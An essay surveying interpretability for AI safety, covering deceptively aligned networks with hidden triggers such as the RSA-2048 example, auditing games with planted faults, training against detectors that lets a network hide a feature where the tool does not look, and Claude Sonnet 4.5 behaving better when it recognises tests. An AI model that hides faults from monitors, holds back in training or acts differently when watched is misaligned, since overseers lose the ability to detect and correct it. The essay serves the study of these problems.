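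*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research group FAR.AI, argues against relying on the hope, held by some researchers, that networks would become robust by themselves as they became more capable. AlphaZero-style game-playing systems were far better than any human in ordinary play but still highly vulnerable to adversarial attack, so worst-case performance may continue to lag behind average performance.

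### Searching over descriptions

Adversaries also can't test a network on inputs they can't create. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) gives an example from Christiano. RSA-2048 is a very large number known to be the product of two primes, but nobody has published the primes. A deceptively aligned network could behave well until the primes appear in its input. It could check a proposed pair with one multiplication, but an adversary would have to find the primes to trigger the bad behaviour. A network could also wait for a date after its training ends.

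Christiano's solution was to let the adversary describe an input instead of creating it. "An input that contains the prime factors of RSA-2048" is a valid description, or pseudo-input. Hubinger proposed that for each description, an overseer, such as a person who can consult the network itself, should estimate the probability that a matching input will occur when the network is in use and the probability that the network would then behave unacceptably. The risk is the product of the two. If the factors have a 10 percent chance of appearing and the network would certainly misbehave if they did, the risk is 10 percent. The adversary looks for the description with the highest risk, and training penalizes the network for that risk.

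Nobody has the input, so the overseer can't estimate the second probability by running the network and has to rely on knowledge of how the network works. Hubinger wanted interpretability tools that would show which conditions a network's decisions depend on and what it would do in situations that nobody can create. Without them, he wrote, the approach, which was meant to make the search for failures more powerful, "seems to have little chance of working". He thought an overseer should distrust an opaque network by default, so the hardest requirement was that training could produce a network that performs well and is transparent enough to be cleared.

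Christiano had argued that the necessary inspection might be feasible. Gradient descent improves only the parts of a network that affect its behaviour in training, so a part that is never used there can't have become good at anything. A network that can do skilful harm must therefore use the same abilities on its training examples. In the RSA example, it would have to check ordinary inputs for the factors too, so researchers might find this check by studying its activations on data they already have. He called this argument extremely subtle and warned that it could easily go wrong.

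He also warned that if developers keep retraining a network to remove every failure their tools reveal, they may eliminate only the failures they can understand. He thought it would be better to treat a single potential catastrophe found with these tools as a near miss and rethink the whole project.

### Proofs and safety cases by 2026

Verification tools have improved a great deal since 2017. The best ones can handle some image networks with millions of parameters, but they usually still prove only that the answer stays the same under small changes to a particular input. Network size is a poor guide to a proof's value, because even a large network can be easy to verify if the permitted changes are small enough. Nobody has proved that a leading language model acts as its developers intend, or found a way to state that property mathematically.

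Developers instead rely on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The evidence comes mainly from tests of what a model can do and from safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access. Such evidence can be convincing when a model is clearly too weak to cause serious harm. As models become more capable, the argument depends more on how well the safeguards work and on whether the model behaved normally in the tests.

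Researchers have also sketched a safety case for a slightly superhuman model that a company would use internally to automate alignment research. Its developers would train it through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and would keep correcting it while it was in use. The safety case relies on the setting being low-stakes, meaning that a few mistakes are acceptable, and on the model exploring enough different behaviour during training for debate to correct its faults. A model that deliberately held back would violate the second condition, and its training scores might not reveal that it had done so.

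## Inspecting a network before it is used

Developers who suspect that a model is holding back can inspect its internals for the reason. Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* lists, in order of importance, four ways Olah thought interpretability could make advanced AI safer. Olah replied that the account was accurate, though he credited many of the ideas to colleagues.

### Second chances and better designs

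The most important use was auditing, in which developers would examine a network with every interpretability tool they had before releasing it, to find out what it had learned. If it had learned a dangerous proxy for the intended goal, they would discard it and train another. Olah compared this to a mulligan, the free second shot that golfers sometimes allow each other. He wanted developers to audit their systems throughout development as well as before release. But he expected auditing to help as long as the system wasn't actively trying to deceive the tools, a condition that excludes deceptive alignment, the case that most worried Hubinger.

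Olah also hoped that engineers would stop designing networks by trial and error. If they understood why a network worked, they could improve it deliberately and would have a better idea of how it might fail. He expected attitudes to change too, as they would among people who had only seen bridges made from piles of wood. Such people may not realize what could go wrong with a bigger bridge, but once they have seen an engineer analyse one, they will notice when nobody has done the analysis.

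In the discussion below *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah gave an example from InceptionV1. The neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature all form in one place, so an engineer who wanted the network to judge curvature better might add neurons there. But Olah admitted that while his team was working this out, someone else had added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results. Interpretability has sometimes been more useful. Potts mentions that in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find an image classifier that was among the best of its time.

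The main safety objection to deliberate design is that it would also make AI more powerful. Olah accepted this but thought the harm would come only with a larger benefit. He argued that if understanding networks never helps engineers compete, it won't speed up AI but developers can still use it for audits, whereas if it does help, the whole field will move to methods that make safety easier. One reader worried about an intermediate case, where engineers understand enough to build more capable systems but not enough to make them safe.

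### Rewarding the right reasons

The third use was feedback on how a network reaches its answers. People usually train a network by rewarding its outputs. With good enough tools, they could also reward or penalize what happens inside it, as teachers give marks for showing the working. This could correct a fault that rarely affects the outputs people see during training. But *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had already warned in 2018 that training a model to look right in the paper's interface "may lead to the model fooling us".

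This could happen without any intention to deceive. Suppose a network that approves loans uses the applicant's sex, which its developers want to prevent. They have a tool that reads sex from neuron a, and they train the network to minimize

E + 0.2 × D,

where E is the error in predicting who repays and D is the tool's score, from 0 (no trace of sex in neuron a) to 1. In this invented example, the error is lower if the network uses sex.

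| Network | E | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses sex, stored in neuron a | 0.10 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Doesn't use sex | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Uses sex, stored in neuron b | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The third network, which still uses sex but stores it where the tool doesn't look, has the lowest total, which is the best score under the formula. Gradient descent might instead settle on the second network, which is what the developers want. Auditors using the same tool would find nothing wrong with either network, so they would need a different tool that had played no part in the training.

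Olah's team was working on a possible remedy called model diffing, which compares the concepts used by two networks, or by one network at two stages of training. An overseer who used it to follow the loan network through training might see the information about sex move from one neuron to the other, if the comparison covered both.

The problem is still unsolved for lie detectors, which are meant to detect from a model's activations whether it is being honest. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, an article from FAR.AI, suggests that developers could use such detectors to train models if the detectors remained reliable during that training, but adds that "the research is not there yet".

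### Learning from a network without letting it act

Many safety researchers assumed that advanced AI would consist of agents, which act in the world on their own. Olah's fourth use for interpretability was to avoid building agents. Developers would train a network only to predict data, study what it had learned, and then decide for themselves how to use that knowledge. His colleague Nick Cammarata named this microscope AI. For example, people could examine the knowledge of language that Google Translate must contain, instead of using the program to get translations.

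A network used in this way has fewer opportunities to manipulate anyone, because people don't act on its advice. But a company with a microscope would have to extract the knowledge before using it, whereas an agent could do the work itself. Olah agreed that microscopes probably couldn't compete with agents. He thought they might be practical for a while if one group of developers had excellent tools and a long lead over the rest.

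People had also learned very little by this method. Daniel Filan, who reviewed Hubinger's post about a year later, used the board game Go as a test case. Strong Go programs had changed how people played, but players had learned from the programs' moves and estimates of who was winning. Filan knew of nothing new that people had learned about Go by looking inside the networks.

Schut and colleagues (2023) later got a better result with chess. They extracted concepts from AlphaZero, which had learned the game by playing against itself, and helped expert players learn them. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that microscope AI was unpromising. He acknowledged the chess study in a later review of his post, but noted that AlphaZero is itself an agent and said he expected future general-purpose systems to be able to explain such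 concepts to people directly. That would be easier, but people would have to trust the explanation.

### The auditing game

Olah's team at OpenAI used an "auditing game" to measure progress in auditing. One researcher alters a network. Another receives only the altered network and has to use interpretability tools to work out exactly what changed, without looking at examples of the network's mistakes. In Hubinger's example, the altered network classifies images that contain both dogs and cats as rifles.

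One player knows what changed, so the game can show whether a tool finds something true. The team wanted its methods to catch problems reliably instead of needing to "get lucky". But Hubinger's post gives no results, and Filan asked in a review how well the auditors had done since.

An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the rifle fault, because most ImageNet photographs have one main subject. To see how an auditor might find it, suppose that the first researcher added a single neuron, so that the score for "rifle" became

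r + 10 × ReLU(d + c − 1.5).

Here r is the original score, and d and c measure the evidence for a dog and a cat on a scale from 0 to 1. A dog or a cat alone gives ReLU(1 − 1.5) = 0. A clear view of both gives ReLU(2 − 1.5) = 0.5, which adds 5 to the score. The auditor could have tried any of the tools available in 2019.

| Tool | What it could find | Why it could miss the rifle rule |
|---|---|---|
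| Feature visualization of the "rifle" class | Unexpected things that raise the score | In an image of noise, d and c are near 0, where small changes to them have no effect, so only r grows |
| Scoring neurons against labelled concepts | Neurons that match a concept on the list | The list contains dogs and cats but has no entry for the two together |
| Saliency maps | The parts of a given photograph that mattered | A photograph without both animals doesn't activate the rule |
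| TCAV | Whether a concept chosen by the user affects a class | In photographs of rifles, a slight increase in d doesn't change the score |
| Reading the weights | The added neuron and its connections | There are too many neurons to study closely |

The auditor could succeed by applying feature visualization to the added neuron and maximizing its sum before ReLU. The resulting image should show a dog and a cat, and the weight of 10 would connect the neuron to "rifle". But the auditor would have to reach that neuron first. Inspecting the roughly 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1 at one minute each would take 167 hours, or about four working weeks.

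The task would be harder if the first researcher had retrained the network on mislabelled images. Retraining would probably spread the rule over many small changes to existing weights, including the ambiguous weights of polysemantic neurons such as the one that responds to both cats and cars.

Even a good explanation of the whole network might leave out the rifle rule. In the discussion of Hubinger's post, Gabriel Goh of Olah's team suggested, as a working definition, that an explanation is faithful if an interpretable version of the network could replace the original without affecting its final accuracy. Under this definition, researchers could remove any weights that didn't affect accuracy. The rifle rule would affect hardly any test images, so a version without it could meet Goh's standard. An auditor needs an explanation that also covers rare inputs, and accuracy on a test set can't show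 whether it does.

### What a clean audit is worth

An auditor who suspects the rifle rule can confirm it by showing the network a dog with a cat, but an auditor who finds nothing learns much less. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 networks have a serious fault, and that an audit finds half of these faults and never raises a false alarm. Then 50 faulty networks and 900 sound ones pass, so a network that passes has a 5.3 percent chance of being faulty (50/950), compared with 10 percent before the audit.

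The result is worse when faults are common. If 900 of the 1,000 networks are faulty, 450 faulty networks and 100 sound ones pass, so 82 percent of those that pass are faulty. Developers who kept training new networks until one passed would probably end up with a faulty one. Olah's second chance is therefore most useful to developers whose training method already works fairly well.

In 2019 nobody knew what share of faults an audit would find. The auditing game could provide an estimate, but only for the kinds of fault that researchers think of planting. The game is also easier than a real audit because the auditor knows there is a fault to find and can keep looking. To correct for this, the researcher who plants the faults could sometimes hand over an unaltered network.

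The estimate would be least useful for a system that deceives the tools. If such a system could keep its internals looking normal, every faulty network would pass, and a clean audit would leave the chance of a fault at 10 percent. Interpretability in 2019 was therefore better suited to detecting faults than to ruling them out.

### Audits of language models

By 2025 researchers had tried a version of the auditing game on language models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described it that April in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. A "red team" deliberately gave a model an alignment problem, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" had to work out what was wrong. Amodei reported that multiple teams succeeded, some of them with the help of interpretability tools.

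This shows that auditors can find a planted fault in a model far more complicated than InceptionV1. It is weaker evidence that the tools helped, because Amodei does not say how well the teams would have done without them. He presents the exercise as practical experience with methods that Anthropic still needed to scale up.

Methods that use only a model's text may also do well in such exercises. For example, an auditor can write the first few words of a model's reply and let the model continue. A reader of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a 2025 essay by Neel Nanda, remarked that this had seemed very powerful in auditing research, but suspected that it worked because researchers hadn't put much effort into training their altered models to seem normal. Companies train their chatbots much more thoroughly to seem friendly, so a commercial model's text may reveal less about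 it. In that case, exercises with altered models would understate the value of inspecting a model's internals.

Developers publish the results of a new model's safety tests in a system card, and some now examine the model's internals as part of those tests. Anthropic did this before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, as Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and when it recognized one, it chose the most ethical action.

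A team led by Jack Lindsey therefore tried to make the model less aware that it was taking a test. They used a steering vector, a direction v in the model's activations that represents a concept, here the recognition of tests. Researchers can estimate such a direction by subtracting the average activations for one set of texts from those for another. They then replace the activations h with

h − αv,

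where α sets the strength of the change. With this direction subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour at a rate of roughly 8 percent.

The experiment gave Anthropic good reason to distrust the score of 0 percent, but the true rate of bad behaviour in real use could be higher or lower than 8 percent. It could be higher because the change only partly solved the problem, or lower because altering a model's activations may cause bad behaviour that wouldn't otherwise occur. Random changes of the same size could serve as a control, as in the erasure experiments.

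Nanda and his colleagues cite the result as a success for interpretability but don't report repeating it. The weights of Sonnet 4.5 aren't public, so outsiders can check the result only if Anthropic gives them access. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) noted that simple steering had been more effective in this case than more complex techniques.

### Amodei's deadline

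Amodei argued in his essay that interpretability was in a race with AI. He thought that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how they worked. He wrote that asking a model whether it is deceptive is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist, in that the answer may be informative but nobody should rely on it.

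He also thought that evidence from inside models could settle the argument over deceptive AI. Some people found the theoretical case that AI might be deceptive convincing and others found it laughable, and he sympathized with both. Nobody had observed a model having a deceitful or power-hungry thought in a realistic situation. If researchers observed one, or searched properly and found none, the two sides could discuss that evidence instead of theory alone.

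Amodei's long-term aim was a scan like a medical MRI that would be very likely to reveal a tendency to lie, a desire for power or a weakness that users could exploit. Developers would scan a model, try to correct any problem with further training and scan it again. This cycle carries some of the risk of training against a tool, since developers would keep the changes that improved the scan results.

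Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei was more cautious, saying he would bet strongly that it could become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI between 2030 and 2035. By his estimates, powerful AI could arrive several years before that.

To narrow the gap, he asked more researchers to join the field and urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on it. He supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, arguing that democracies could use part of a one- or two-year lead to improve their tools. He didn't want governments to require scans, because it wasn't clear what such a law should specify. Instead, he proposed making companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability.

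Amodei said openly that the company he runs hopes to profit from interpretability, but he also acknowledged that much work remained. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the roughly 30 million features Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet were at most about 3 percent of the total.

### Segerie's critique

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Segerie argued that even a complete list of a model's features wouldn't show whether it was safe. If an auditor finds a neuron that responds to guns, the network may be dangerous, or it may just be able to recognize a gun. The abilities that worried him, such as hacking, come from combinations of parts that are harmless by themselves.

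Segerie also doubted that auditors would find anything they could recognize as deception. He quoted Hubinger's argument that a deceptive model needn't be planning its deception at the time of the audit. A robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle, and a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may have no plan for doing so, yet still take the opportunity when it comes. Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two would help at all against deception. Segerie thought the field had reached level two.

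His broadest objection was that researchers could usually achieve the same goal more easily without interpretability. They could instead monitor a model's written reasoning, or create small deceptive models and study how they behave. He expected that if Google DeepMind discovered that one of its language models was deceptive, it would do so mainly with ordinary prompts. He also feared that partial understanding would give people a false sense of control.

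Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, strongly disagreed with this way of judging a young science. He wrote that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone understood it. He considered interpretability the best available route to a principled understanding of deep learning, and thought this alone justified the work. Ngo's argument is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't help a developer who has to decide this year whether a particular model is safe to release.

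In his later review, Segerie softened some of his claims, including that auditing for deception was "out of reach", which he now called a little too strong. Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he had expected, and simple probes had detected models trained to misbehave in response to a certain trigger. But he pointed out that an autoencoder trained on such a model's activity without the trigger wouldn't reveal a feature for deception. He also noted that the first major investigations of deception in AI had relied on the models' behaviour.

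### Nanda's argument against relying on one method

Nanda helped make interpretability popular among safety researchers and once believed it was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. The argument is that a clever deceptive system can tell its developers whatever they want to hear, but faking its internal workings would be much harder. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda replied that people who argue this way judge behavioural tests by a stricter standard than interpretability.

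Interpretability tools make mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool them. Nanda thought it would be especially hard to prove that a model contains no mechanism for deception, and asked whether an auditor would have to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 percent of the model.

To get around this, one reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another replied that, as far as they knew, no explanation had accounted for more than 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny part of a model that it covered. Nanda added that a model might combine many rules of thumb that each made sense to its auditors and still do something they hadn't foreseen.

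He wanted developers to use interpretability as one of several imperfect layers of defence. An extra layer can help even if it is worse than the existing ones, but only if it catches failures that they miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20 percent of dangerous models and an internal check misses 50 percent. If their mistakes are independent, only 10 percent of dangerous models get past both. If the internal check misses every model that the tests miss, the figure stays at 20 percent.

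Some internal checks, such as probes, need so little computation that they can run all the time. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", calling them simple, boring and effective. But he would be shocked if a probe could detect deception with more than 99 percent confidence in a new generation of models and in situations unlike those it was trained on. Researchers would also struggle to show that a probe could do this. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) attribute that difficulty to a shortage of reliably labelled examples in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*.

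Another reader of Nanda's essay doubted that internal evidence would persuade other people that a model was deceptive. If that reader is right, Amodei's hope of settling the argument by reading a model's thoughts may be too optimistic. The work on Sonnet 4.5 suggests a compromise. Lindsey's team changed the model's activations, but the evidence was misbehaviour that anyone could judge.

### Google DeepMind's change of aims

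By the end of 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, wrote that the team was disappointed with the progress of this work, both its own and other people's. Most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered most, that of large models reasoning at length and acting in complex environments. The team decided to work directly on safety problems, whether or not the solutions counted as interpretability.

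The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. The team had spent much of 2024 making the autoencoders' reconstructions more accurate, but nobody could say how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. The researchers learned more from practical tests. They had expected autoencoder features to work better than plain probes on unfamiliar inputs, but the probes did better in the comparison on harmful requests.

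They now recommend choosing a proxy task, a task whose measurable result would be real evidence of progress towards safety. They advise starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe, and developing something more complicated only if these fail. One of the suggested tasks is to discover the hidden goal of a model that someone has deliberately altered, so Olah's auditing game is still in use despite the change of aims.

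Some readers thought the team was giving up too much. One argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their discoveries would change the world, and that researchers who always ask about the practical benefit will miss the most important ideas. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns of a bad compromise in which researchers do the extra work of looking inside models but have to drop any research that doesn't quickly improve a score. Nanda and his colleagues argued that more researchers should choose problems on which they could tell whether they were making progress. They didn't claim that ambitious work should stop, and they couldn't rule out that it would succeed with more time.

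Proxy tasks are a sensible response to the field's long-standing lack of a standard, but like the auditing game, they let a team practise only on faults that somebody has thought to plant. The ambitious programme was meant to find faults nobody had thought of as well, and its supporters can't yet say when it will be able to.
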